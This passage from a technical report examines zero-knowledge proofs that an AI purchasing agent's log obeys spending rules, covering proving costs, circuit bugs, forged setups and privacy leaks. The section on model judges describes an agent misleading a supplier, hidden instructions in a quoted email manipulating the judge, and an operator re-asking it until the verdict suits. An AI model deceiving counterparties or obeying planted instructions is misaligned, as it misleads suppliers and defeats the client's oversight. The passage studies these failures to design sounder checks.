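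Londhe and colleagues' tests on payment emails, with circuits of around a million constraints, put Groth16's speed on a laptop at roughly 30,000 to 140,000 constraints per second. The memory column below covers only the proving key, which holds about 384 bytes of curve points per constraint.

| Work | Constraints each | Number | Total | Proving time | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 150 | 10,000 | 1.5 million | 11 to 52 seconds | 0.6 GB |
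| Poseidon hashing | 243 | 50,000 | 12 million | 1.5 to 7 minutes | 5 GB |
| EdDSA, matching curve | 4,500 | 10,000 | 45 million | 5 to 26 minutes | 17 GB |
| SHA-256 hashing | 27,000 | 50,000 | 1.35 billion | 2.7 to 13 hours | 520 GB |
| ECDSA | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 billion | 20 to 95 hours | 3,800 GB |

With Poseidon and no signatures, the operator could prove the day's compliance on a laptop in two to eight minutes. With SHA-256, the proving time might be acceptable for an overnight run, but the key wouldn't fit in a laptop's memory. With an ECDSA signature on every entry as well, the laptop might need more than a day to prove one day's log. These estimates assume that proving time grows in proportion to the number of constraints, but in practice it grows slightly faster.

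A server with a hash-based proof system would be faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a time of 463 seconds to commit to and prove a polynomial with 2²⁸ (about 268 million) coefficients on a high-end server processor. If each constraint adds one coefficient, the SHA-256 log would take about 39 minutes, the Poseidon log about 24 seconds, and the ECDSA signatures almost five hours.

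The proofs cost a modest amount of money. Solberg (2026) reports that a proof in *Sable*, a system for proving the output of language models, cost 6.4 cents and took 92.5 seconds on a rented graphics processor (GPU), or about $2.50 an hour. If the server cost the same, the proof would cost about $1.60 a day for the SHA-256 log and two cents for the Poseidon log. The ECDSA signatures would add about $12.

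GPUs can reduce the extra proving time that ordinary hash functions require. Solberg also built a circuit for BLAKE3, which works on bits as SHA-256 does, and measured 2.8 microseconds of proving per 64-byte block. At that speed, 50,000 blocks would take 0.14 seconds. A usable proof would take longer, because that figure excludes committing to the circuit's values and Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Still, Solberg expects an arithmetic-friendly hash to make a large hashing circuit only several times faster to prove, even though the constraint counts above differ by a factor of 110. Operators with a modern GPU prover therefore have less reason to change their hash function than those counts suggest.

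Adding zero knowledge to such systems may not slow proving much. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from the proving company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to a related class of hash-based proofs and increases proving time by about 3%. Claude, an AI model, formalized VEIL's main theorems in the proof checker Lean.

### Designing the log for proving

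An operator that plans for proofs when it sets up the log can avoid most of this work.

The agent's operator can compute a Poseidon hash of each log entry when writing it, and send the client the head of the Poseidon chain. It can keep the SHA-256 chain for other uses. Converting an old log later is harder, because it requires a one-time proof that the two chains contain the same entries, and that proof includes all the SHA-256 hashing.

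Signing the chain head instead of every entry removes the signatures from the circuit. The head is public, so the client can check its signature with ordinary software. This doesn't help with separate receipts from a bank, because the operator wants to hide them and the bank chooses their format.

Log entries should contain only the hashes of long texts, with the texts themselves stored elsewhere. Hashing a 4,000-character message stored in the entry takes 63 SHA-256 blocks, or 1.7 million constraints, even if the rule concerns only payments. Amounts and timestamps should be numbers in fixed positions, so that the circuit doesn't have to search for them in text.

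For a spending cap, the operator can avoid the large circuit altogether. Suppose the recorder keeps payments in a separate list and sends the client a Pedersen commitment to each amount. The client can then add up the commitments itself, as in the five-payment example, and the operator only has to supply range proofs. A single combined Bulletproof could cover 255 payments and the unspent remainder, and by the size formula it would be 1,120 bytes. Scaling up Gopalakrishna's measurements gives about 1.4 seconds to make the proof and 0.1 seconds to check it. The client would learn the number of payments, and would still need to know that the recorder listed every payment.

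### Choosing a proof system

Published measurements cover very different tasks, so the times in this table can't be ranked directly. The two rows on payment emails come from the same tests.

| System | Task | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to check | Trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs (Gopalakrishna) | one 32-bit range | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | none |
| Groth16 | payment emails | about 130 bytes | 6.9 to 33 s | 188 ms | one per circuit |
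| UltraHonk, related to PLONK | payment emails | kilobytes | 3.8 to 15.1 s | 1.7 to 5.8 s | one for many circuits |
| Hash-based (Solberg) | a language model reading 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 92.5 s | 19 s | none |
| zkVM (Lin and colleagues) | one turn of an agent's session | up to 1,236 KB | 38 to 40 s | 93 ms | depends on the proof system used |

Bulletproofs work well for proofs about a few numbers, but the time to check them grows with the size of the statement. For the Poseidon log, with its 14 million constraints, a proof would take about 40 minutes to generate and about three minutes to check. A Groth16 proof is always three curve points, so it stays tiny however long the log is. If the rules change often, PLONK and its relatives are more convenient, because they can reuse one setup for every circuit up to a maximum size. Halo2 is in this family, but its original form needs no setup.

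Xia and colleagues compared elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments more closely, using one prover on the same block of a language model with three commitment schemes. The hash-based version took 9.3 seconds to generate a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it, compared with about 14 and 6 seconds for the other two. But its proof was seven times as large, at 6.56 megabytes. The versions also used different fields, so the choice of commitment doesn't explain the whole difference.

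A zkVM makes more work for the prover than a hand-written circuit does. It records the state of a simulated processor after every instruction, then proves that each state follows from the one before, so the amount of work depends on how many instructions the program runs. A program that checked the 10,000-entry log would execute roughly 200 million instructions for SHA-256 alone, unless the zkVM had a special circuit for hashing, as many do. In Lin and colleagues' tests, proving took more than 1,600 times as long as running the programs. A zkVM is therefore most attractive for complicated rules that change often, when an engineer's time costs more than the computing.

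### Combining proofs and meeting deadlines

Proving several statements together can reduce proof size and verification time, but the prover's work still grows with the number of statements. Gopalakrishna combined sixteen 64-bit range proofs into one Bulletproof of 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 bytes for separate proofs. Checking the combined proof took 13.7 milliseconds instead of 28.5, and making it took 173 milliseconds.

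Recursion, which *Reef* uses for long texts, also leaves the verifier with a single proof to check. But the circuit then has to contain a verifier, which can be large. Checking one of Sable's proofs takes 4.2 million BLAKE3 blocks of hashing, down from 17.8 million before improvements. That is 84 times the hashing in the whole 10,000-entry log. Systems designed for recursion have smaller verifiers. The *gkr sumcheck practitioner guide*, an engineer's notes on a working prover, puts each recursive layer at 3.5 seconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU.

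The operator can prove the purchasing agent's log without recursion by splitting it into hourly pieces. Each proof would start from the previous hour's chain head and a commitment to the amount spent so far, and end with new values for both. The client would check that each proof's starting values match the previous proof's ending values. An average hour has about 417 entries. With Poseidon, the laptop would need 4 to 20 seconds for each hour's proof. With SHA-256, it would need 7 to 32 minutes and about 22 gigabytes for the key, which is feasible on a well-equipped machine. Checking all 24 Groth16 proofs would take the client less than five seconds. Busy hours would need more than one piece because the circuit has a fixed number of slots.

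A pair of Bulletproofs is quick enough for a tool call, and could show that the next payment fits within the remaining budget. By Gopalakrishna's estimate, a handoff between agents allows 100 milliseconds to a second, which would be enough time for the sixteen combined range proofs. Proving the whole log takes too long for either and should be done hourly or nightly. Rechecking individual range proofs later takes an auditor 1 to 2 milliseconds each, or 10 to 20 seconds for 10,000.

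### When a model has to judge

A client might also forbid its purchasing agent from sending misleading messages to suppliers. A range proof can't check this, but a language model can classify each message as "allow" or "block". The operator can then prove that a particular model produced that result.

The prover first commits to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and then proves that these weights, applied to a given input, produce a given output. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a small polynomial, which halves the number of terms left to consider. For functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic, the prover shows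 that each pair of input and output appears in a table computed in advance.

The model's arithmetic also has to be exact. Models normally run on rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change with the order in which a GPU adds them. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and specifies every rounding step. The circuit must keep sums from wrapping around in the field. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹.

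The 15-minute proof mentioned earlier came from the 2024 system zkLLM and covered 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Sable (November 2026) took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token, but proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works with a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are about 18.8 megabytes each. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a different way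 to check models, cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt and about 21 seconds to check the proof.

Some reported speeds are harder to interpret. Xia and colleagues list 53 tokens per second for Attestable's 31-billion-parameter model, which would be far faster than the other systems. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its results alpha and hasn't published a separate proving time or the memory required. *NanoZK* (2026) projects a proving time of about two minutes for the small model GPT-2 on GPUs, based on CPU measurements of smaller components.

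A judge can give its verdict in one token, and FlashProve proves a single output token by default. In batches of 24, it handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100, so proving a judgment on 1,024 tokens of text would take about nine seconds. Proving judgments on all 10,000 log entries would take almost 26 hours and produce 188 gigabytes of proofs. The operator would do better to prove judgments only for messages to suppliers. With Sable, proving 10,000 judgments on 4,096 tokens each would cost about $640, compared with a few cents or dollars for the exact rules.

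Privacy is a further obstacle. The operator wants to hide the messages, but the client needs to know which judge read them. A compliance proof would therefore need a public judge and hidden messages, plus a check that the messages match the committed log. FlashProve instead hides the model's weights from a user who already knows the prompt. Sable works with public weights, but its proofs can reveal information about the text.

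Some methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree, then reveals a random sample for the verifier to check. This avoids the minutes needed for a full proof of Llama-2-7B, but the verifier checks only part of the computation and would see some intermediate values, which might reveal parts of a private message.

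### Why a proven verdict can still be wrong

NiyamAI, the August 2026 system that requires a proven verdict before each tool call, applies this approach to agents. Gopalakrishna lists it as a measured system that needs a trusted setup and has no audit log.

The proof shows that the judge returned "allow", but that verdict may be wrong. Suppose the agent tells a supplier that a competitor has offered a lower price, when no such offer exists. A judge that receives only the message can't check the claim, so it may allow the message, and the proof of its verdict will be valid. The supplier could also hide instructions to the judge in a quoted email. If the judge follows them, the proof of the manipulated verdict will also be valid. *KNOX* (2026), which records judges' decisions with secure hardware instead of zero-knowledge proofs, makes the same distinction. A verifier can confirm which judge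 was used, what input it received and what it returned, but only testing can show how often the judge is right.

The tests must use the exact version of the model that the operator runs. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text, though the two scored similarly on a broad knowledge test, at 81.8% and 83.2%. The original judge's error rate therefore may not apply to the version in the proof.

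An operator could also ask the judge several times, with different wording or random choices, and keep the favourable answer. To prevent this, the client should fix the question in advance and accept only one verdict per log entry. In Sable, the random choices depend on a number from the client, so the operator can't select them.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) suggests a safe way to combine a judge with exact rules. If a payment must pass both the spending cap and the judge, even a very bad judge can't let through a payment that the cap alone would have stopped, though it can block legitimate ones. If passing either check were enough, anyone who fooled the judge could bypass the cap.

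## How a proof can verify and still be wrong

A proof of an exact rule can mislead too, even if the log is complete and every amount in it is true. The circuit may enforce a different rule from the one the client wrote, or it may lack an equation it needs, so false values pass. The proof system may have a flaw, or someone may have learned to forge its proofs since it was used. A checker should look for these faults in that order, because the earlier ones take less mathematics to find.

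### When the circuit and the policy disagree

Suppose the client and the operator have agreed that refunds free up budget. One day the agent pays out 1,150 and gets 300 back, so its spending is 850, which is within the limit. If the circuit ignores refunds, it computes 1,150, which is over the limit, and the operator can't produce a proof. The operator will complain, and someone will fix the circuit. Now suppose they agreed that refunds do not free up budget, but the circuit subtracts them anyway. The same spending now breaks the rule, but the proof verifies, so nobody has a reason to check the circuit. Errors that favour the operator are therefore likely to last longer than errors that hurt it.

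An outdated list has the same effect. If the client removes Birch from the approved list on Monday and the operator keeps using last week's circuit, a payment to Birch on Tuesday still passes.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* computes its policy identifier as a hash of the policy's code and version number. The identifier helps only if the circuit evaluates the policy that was hashed. Otherwise the operator could attach the current policy's identifier to a proof of compliance with an older version.

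If the policy is built into the circuit, the client's only link to the rule is the verification key, a short file that its software uses to check proofs without reading the circuit. A key for a cap of 10,000 looks just like a key for a cap of 1,000, since both are lists of curve points. If the operator sends the key with the proof, it can send a key for a looser rule and the check will pass.

Someone other than the prover therefore has to keep the register that links each policy version to its circuit, compiler version, verification key and dates in force. For the purchasing agent, this should be the client, or an auditor if several clients share a circuit. *The Aegis Protocol* notes that a malformed circuit could enable covert non-compliance, and calls for open audits of policy circuits. An open audit doesn't expose the operator's secrets, because they are in the log, not the circuit.

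### When a constraint is missing

A circuit can follow the right policy and still leave a gap. Take the five payments again, but let the last one be 610 instead of 210, so that the total is 1,145. The log records amounts in cents and the cap is in whole units, so the circuit has to divide by 100. The operator supplies a quotient q and a remainder m for each payment, and the circuit checks that

amount = 100q + m

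The last entry in the log is 61,000 cents. Correctly written software supplies q = 610 and m = 0. But if the engineer forgot to check that m is below 100, the operator can supply q = 210 and m = 40,000, which also satisfies the equation. The circuit then adds 120, 75, 300, 40 and 210, for a total of 745 and a slack of 255. Every remaining range check passes, and the client receives a valid proof for a day on which the agent overspent by 145.

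Two seven-bit range checks, one on m and one on 99 − m, would fix this flaw and add about 16 constraints per payment. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the flaw, because honest software always supplies the right remainder. To find it, a tester has to feed the circuit false values on purpose.

A real bug can be as small as one wrong symbol. In Circom, `=` gives a variable a value, while `<==` also adds a constraint that forces the value to be right. According to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, a bug found in 2019 came from a common library using `=` instead of `<==`. It could have let someone drain Tornado Cash, a service for private payments.

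*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) collects 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, mostly from security audits. Of these, 124 let a prover get a false statement accepted. Ninety-nine of the 141 were in circuits, and 95 of those were due to too few constraints. The most common causes were mistakes in translating ordinary logic into equations (34) and missing checks on inputs (25). The sample came mainly from critical and high-impact findings, so dangerous bugs probably make up a smaller share of all bugs.

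Automatic tools catch only some of these bugs. In a later survey also called *SoK* for short, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) extended the collection's Circom bugs from 29 to 70 and ran six tools on them. Together, the tools found 32 of the 70 when the faulty code stood alone, but only 11 of 56 in complete projects. None detected any of the six errors in a circuit's overall design. A tool that isn't given the client's policy also can't detect that a circuit departs from it.

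The software underneath the circuit can also be at fault. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested four toolchains for circuit languages by injecting false witnesses and found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in zkVMs, which also contain circuits. The maintainers confirmed and patched all 14.

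Formal verification can prove that a circuit has no missing constraints, which testing cannot. But a proof checker will accept a correct proof of a misstated theorem, and the result also depends on what the proof assumes. Kolozyan and colleagues point out that the proofs for the zkVM OpenVM assume the soundness of the argument that ties its separate circuits together.

#### What faulty checks have cost

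The cryptocurrency Zcash hides payments in a pool called Orchard. In May 2026 the security engineer Taylor Hornby, working with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, found a flaw in Orchard's circuit. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Orchard package* (2026) traces it to a missing copy constraint, an equation that forces two places in a circuit to hold the same value. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, explain that anyone who knew of the flaw could have created unlimited counterfeit coins at any time since May 2022. They think it unlikely that anyone did, but no one can confirm this from the cryptography, because the proofs hide the data that would show it.

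A client that had accepted a year of proofs from a faulty circuit would have the same problem. But it would have the commitments to each day's log, so it could ask the operator to prove every day again with a repaired circuit. An operator whose agent had overspent couldn't produce all the new proofs. Producing them also requires the operator to have kept the logs and blinding values.

In June 2026 an attacker stole about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, an abandoned service for private transactions whose contract nobody could patch. Halborn's *Explained* (2026) found that the transactions covered by the proof were not necessarily the ones the contract settled. Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* (2026) adds that the attacker did not need to steal a key or break the proof system. A client would make a similar mistake if it checked a proof about 256 log entries and treated it as covering all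 300.

### When the proof system fails

#### Setup secrets

Groth16 is only as safe as its trusted setup, and its checking equation shows why. A pairing, written e(P, Q), combines two curve points in such a way that multiplying either point by a number raises the result to that power. The proof consists of three points A, B and C. The verifier computes a point X from the public inputs and accepts if

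e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(X, γ) · e(C, δ)

where α, β, γ and δ come from the verification key. In the last phase of the setup, the participants multiply δ by secret random numbers, so that δ = tγ for some t that nobody should know. Someone who does know t can copy A = α and B = β from the key and set C = −X/t. The last two factors then cancel, and the equation holds for any public inputs. This person could "prove" that the agent stayed under its cap without having a log at all.

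If nobody performs the last phase of the setup, t stays at 1, so it isn't secret. zkSecurity describes two services that had made this mistake with Circom and snarkjs, which the authorization prototype also uses. In February 2026 an attacker forged 29 withdrawals from one of them, Veil, and took its entire balance, worth about $5,000. Well-meaning hackers emptied the other, Foom, of about $1.4 million before anyone could steal it.

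Anyone can compare γ and δ in a key and reject it if they match. Even if they differ, somebody may still have kept t. The setup is safe if at least one participant deleted its secret number, so the client should take part rather than rely on a setup run by the operator.

#### Challenges that the prover can predict

The Fiat–Shamir transform is secure only if the prover can't adjust anything after seeing the hash that serves as the challenge. In the earlier toy example, suppose the hash covers a but not the public value y. The prover picks a = 8 and gets, say, e = 5 from the hash. It then picks the answer z = 9 and solves for a y that fits, y = 12. The check passes because 2⁹ and 8 × 12⁵ are both 6 modulo 23. In a group of realistic size, the prover can choose an a whose exponent it doesn't know, and so appear to prove knowledge of a secret it doesn't have.

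*Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a post on a research forum, uses the name strong Fiat–Shamir for the safe version, which also hashes the public values. For a compliance proof, the hash has to cover the log commitment, the rule, the date and every commitment made during the proof. Chaliasos and colleagues trace one family of errors in this hashing, known as Frozen Heart, to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the proof systems. In June 2025, zkSecurity found a related error in software for confidential transfers on the Solana blockchain. The error was in how the software handled the challenges in an either-or proof, the kind that shows a hidden bit is 0 or 1.

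In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that even strong Fiat–Shamir can fail. They attacked proofs based on GKR, a widely used protocol that works backwards from a circuit's outputs to its inputs with the sumcheck method. A simplified case shows the idea. A circuit has two outputs, u and v, and both should be 0 if the log complies. To save work, the verifier draws a random number r and checks only that

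(1 − r)u + rv = 0

To check that two outputs, u and v, are both 0, the verifier tests whether (1 − r)u + rv = 0. If either is nonzero, at most one value of r passes the test, so a random r almost always catches this. But under Fiat–Shamir r is a hash, so a malicious circuit can compute it and output u = r and v = r − 1. With r = 5, the outputs are 5 and 4, and −4 × 5 + 5 × 4 = 0, so the verifier accepts them as zeros.

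Choosing a better hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can build any hash function into the circuit. Ordinary testing doesn't help either. The three researchers showed that, for any circuit, an attacker can build another that computes the same function but allows false proofs.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier called the situations highly contrived and didn't expect practical attacks. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) has since extended the method to systems that generate their equations from a program, including variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. It also proves that a simple change, deriving the first challenge from the generated equations instead of the program, restores security.

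In each of these attacks, the attacker writes the circuit or the program, so a client faces little risk from these attacks if its own engineers or an auditor write the circuit. A client that lets the operator supply a program for a zkVM should ask how the system derives its first challenge.

#### Conjectures behind hash-based proofs

In a hash-based proof, the prover commits to long tables that should contain the values of simple polynomials, and the verifier opens a few random positions. The verifier tests a random mixture of the tables instead of testing each one separately. Developers need to know how reliably a bad table spoils the mixture to determine how many positions the verifier must open.

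Suppose the tables are four times as long as the polynomials require. Under the most optimistic conjecture, each opened position adds about two bits of security, so the usual target of 128 bits takes 64 positions. Under the older proven bound, each position adds about one bit, so the same target takes 128 positions and a larger proof.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the most optimistic conjectures. *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) then gave a simple counterexample for the kind of structured tables that proof systems commonly use. These results remove the justification for the most aggressive settings, though they don't show how to forge a proof. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* confirms that developers had used the conjecture to choose parameters. The podcast Zero Knowledge describes the damage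 as a slight loss of conjectured security, but a client that needs to rely on a proof in a dispute should still ask for settings based on a proven bound and accept the larger proof.

### When the proof gets old

An auditor may want to check a 2026 purchase in 2033. By then, a quantum computer or a new mathematical method may be able to compute discrete logarithms, which here means finding the number h for which H = hG. A Pedersen commitment would then no longer be binding, but it would still hide the committed value.

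In a tiny group where the multiples of G repeat after eleven, let H = 3G. The operator commits to 7 with the blinding value 2, which gives 7G + 2H = 13G = 2G. An operator who knows that H = 3G can also open this commitment as 4, with the blinding value 3, because 4G + 3H is also 13G. The commitment therefore no longer binds the operator to any value. It still hides the 7, because each value from 0 to 10 has exactly one blinding value that gives 2G, and even unlimited computing power can't reveal which pair the operator used. No commitment can be both hiding and binding against unlimited computing power, because if it could hold any value, that power would be enough to find a second opening.

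The amounts stay secret only if nothing else reveals the blinding values. In zkLedger, the shared ledger described earlier, anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could recover the blinding value from an audit token and then work out the amount.

Groth16 proofs and Bulletproofs would also become forgeable. In 2033 an operator could make a false proof about 2026 and backdate it. A trusted timestamp prevents this. An independent service signs a hash of the proof, the commitment and the public inputs, together with the time, which shows that the proof existed before anyone could forge it. A timestamp on the commitment alone isn't enough, because the operator could later open the commitment to any amount. If the service also timestamps a blinded SHA-256 hash of the log, the operator stays bound to that log even after discrete logarithms become feasible to compute. The timestamp's signature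 must also resist forgery, so the service should use a post-quantum algorithm, and someone must renew the timestamp before that algorithm weakens.

The designs for agents are not ready for quantum attacks. *The Aegis Protocol* requires post-quantum signatures but uses Halo2 proofs, whose soundness rests on discrete logarithms. A dishonest agent with a quantum computer could therefore forge proof of its own compliance, even though the signatures would still prevent impersonation. Hash-based proofs don't depend on discrete logarithms, which is a good reason to choose them for records that must last.

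The question became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies describe them as no immediate threat to the public and are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. As The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes, the statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect Pedersen commitments, Bulletproofs or Groth16.

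According to the statement, the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards cover encryption keys and signatures, not zero-knowledge proofs. One is built on ordinary hash functions, which is mildly reassuring for proofs that use SHA-256 but not for those that use Poseidon. Newer schemes can also fail. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, researchers using an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. The newly announced weaknesses have always existed, so someone else may have found them earlier, and a timestamp protects only against forgery methods that nobody knew when the service issued it.

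### What to check before accepting a proof

1. Take the verification key from the policy owner's register, never from the operator, and confirm that it belongs to the policy version in force on the day in question.
2. Have someone independent rebuild the circuit from its source and confirm that it matches the key.
3. Compare every public input with your own records: the log commitment, the number of entries, the dates, the cap and the supplier list. If the proof has a "compliant" output, read it.
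4. Ask for the results of tests with false witnesses, such as a negative payment or an oversized remainder, and ask whether the auditors also reviewed the deployed keys and software.
5. For Groth16, check that γ and δ differ, and that you or someone you trust contributed to the setup.
6. Ask what the Fiat–Shamir hash covers, and whether the security settings rest on a proven bound or a conjecture.
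7. Look up security advisories for the exact versions of the compiler, circuit library and proof system.
8. Have the proof, commitment and public inputs timestamped on arrival, and store them with the key, the circuit's source and the checking software.
9. Require the operator to keep the log and blinding values for as long as anyone may question the proof, so that it can prove the same day again if a flaw comes to light.

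## What the verifier can still learn

A zero-knowledge proof hides the log, but a client can still work out anything that follows from the public input and the fact that the statement is true. The formal definition allows this because the simulator gets the public input and only has to imitate proofs of true statements. If the approved list had only one supplier, a proof that every payee is on the list would reveal the payee. A proof that the agent spent at most zero would reveal that the total was exactly zero.

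### Asking again with a different cap

Take the day on which the five payments came to 745. The client has a valid proof that the total is at most 1,000. Suppose it may now choose a new cap as often as it likes, and the operator either sends a proof or says that it can't. The client picks each cap to halve the range that remains:

| Cap | Proof? | Total must be |
|---|---|---|
| 511 | no | 512 to 1,000 |
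| 767 | yes | 512 to 767 |
| 639 | no | 640 to 767 |
| 703 | no | 704 to 767 |
| 735 | no | 736 to 767 |
| 751 | yes | 736 to 751 |
| 743 | no | 744 to 751 |
| 747 | yes | 744 to 747 |
| 745 | yes | 744 or 745 |
| 744 | no | 745 |

Ten yes-or-no answers reveal the total, even though each proof is zero-knowledge. Since k answers can distinguish 2ᵏ possibilities, twenty are enough for any whole-number total below 1,048,576, which covers every amount up to 10,485.75 if the total is counted in cents. At the speeds measured for the Proof Gateway, the operator's software could make twenty proofs in about a quarter of a second.

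Other rules are open to the same attack. A client that may choose the supplier list can remove one name at a time and learn from forty questions exactly which suppliers the agent paid. A client that may choose the period can find the totals up to 12:00 and 12:05, then subtract to get the amount paid in between. Verifiers can also pool their answers. If a lender with a cap of 700 gets no proof and the client with a cap of 1,000 gets one, together they know that the total is between 701 and 1,000.

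This problem came up with ages in OpenID Connect, a standard that lets websites ask an identity provider about a user. In the developers' discussion thread *claims for age verification*, one participant warned that a flexible query language would let a website work out a user's real birthdate by making multiple requests.

### What a refusal reveals

Six of the ten answers in the table were refusals. In the Proof Gateway's trading example, the honest software refuses to make a proof for the $12.5 million order, so the risk agent learns that the order is over $10 million. The check is meant to reveal this if the cap was agreed, but it is a leak if the verifier chose the cap to probe the data. *OpenID Connect Advanced Syntax for Claims (ASC) 1.0* (Fett, 2026), a draft extension of the same standard, gives the example of a request that the provider must abort unless the user's first name is Max.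 If the provider aborts it, the website learns that the user has another name.

An operator that refuses any question whose true answer would reveal too much can leak that answer by refusing. Suppose it refuses whenever the true answer would leave fewer than 100 possible totals. The client, which knows only that the total is between 0 and 1,000, asks whether it is at most 50. If the total is 745, the answer "no" leaves 950 possibilities, so the operator gives it. If the total is 30, the answer "yes" would leave only 51, so the operator refuses, and the client learns from the refusal that the total is at most 50.

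*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* notes that denials can themselves disclose data. To prevent this, the operator should decide without looking at the hidden data, refusing the question if either answer would leave fewer than 100 possible totals. *Query Auditing*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, calls this approach simulatable auditing. It means refusing some harmless questions, including this one when the total is 745.

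### What the public inputs reveal

The number of entries can narrow down the amounts. Suppose the client knows that nothing the agent buys costs less than 180. If it sees five payments and a valid proof that the total is within the 1,000 cap, it knows that the total is between 900 and 1,000 and that no payment was above 280, because the other four came to at least 720.

If the operator proves the log in short pieces, such as one per hour, and publishes the number of entries in each, the client can see when the agent was busy. The operator can prevent this by using the same number of slots for every piece and keeping the number of filled slots secret.

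The size of a secret supplier list can hint at its contents. If it drops from 40 to 39 the day after a public dispute with Birch, an observer can guess that Birch was removed. A circuit that multiplies one factor per supplier reveals the exact size, unless the operator pads the list. A Merkle tree with six levels reveals only that the list has at most 64 entries.

### The unsalted hashes in zk-MCP

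zk-MCP, which counts the types of message in a finished session, also publishes a Poseidon hash of each message and its length. Jing and Qi don't include anything random in these hashes. Since the circuit accepts only eight different messages, one for each known type, the audit service can hash all eight and compare the results with the published hashes. It will then know every message in the session, in order.

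The counts alone don't reveal the order. A session with five queries, two payments and one cancellation could have happened in 168 orders, and the hashes show which one occurred. The order was the only information the published circuit could still have hidden, so in practice the circuit hides nothing from the audit service.

This contradicts the paper's own definition of privacy. In that definition, an adversary chooses two messages, m₀ and m₁, and a challenger secretly picks one at random and makes a proof about it. The scheme is private if no feasible adversary can tell which one the challenger picked noticeably better than by guessing. In zk-MCP, the adversary can compute the counts and hash for m₀ and check the proof against them. If the check passes, the message was m₀, and otherwise it was m₁.

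Jing and Qi's proof of privacy relies on the hash being one-way. A one-way hash makes it hard to recover an unpredictable message from its hash value, but it doesn't help when the adversary already has both candidate messages.

The fix is to add a blinding value ρ, usually called a salt when used with hashes, and publish Poseidon(message, length, ρ) instead. The circuit takes ρ as another secret input. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* calls for at least 128 random bits and a new salt for every value. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, uses salted hashes for the same reason in its format for credentials that reveal only selected facts. In zk-MCP, a salt would add at most one Poseidon call per message, or about 243 constraints. The two agents would also have to share the salts to compare the published hashes with their own copies of the messages.

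Salting alone wouldn't satisfy the definition as written, because the counts are public too. If m₀ is a query and m₁ is a payment, the adversary can tell from the counts which one the challenger used. The definition should let the adversary choose only between sessions with the same counts, such as a query followed by a payment and a payment followed by a query. The salted version could meet that definition.

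The widely available proof library gnark had a similar flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2024-45040* (2024) explains that its Groth16 prover could make commitments to secret values that were binding but not hiding. NVD's *CVE-2024-45040 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, warns that an attacker may be able to find small values by trying every possibility. A single payment of up to 1,000.00 would take about 100,000 attempts. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11.0 by adding a random value to each commitment. An operator using an older version could have exposed its payments even with a sound proof of a correct circuit.

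### Which rule, when and how often

Gopalakrishna acknowledges that when an agent sends a proof, the gateway and network observers can still see which rule was invoked, who invoked it, when and how often. In the trading example, every amount is hidden, but if an agent that normally makes 20 checks a day against the order cap makes 300 in one afternoon, a competitor could infer that the agent's client is building or selling a large position. The competitor could also work out that the orders total at most $3 billion, because each is within the $10 million cap.

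The choice of rule can also reveal what the agents are doing. A check that a payee isn't on a sanctions list suggests foreign business, and a check for a medical approval suggests a patient. Gopalakrishna's audit log records the rule, the agents and the result, so a later reader can reconstruct this activity without seeing any amounts. The audit service in zk-MCP also records which two agents took part, when the session started and ended, and how many messages they exchanged.

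### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

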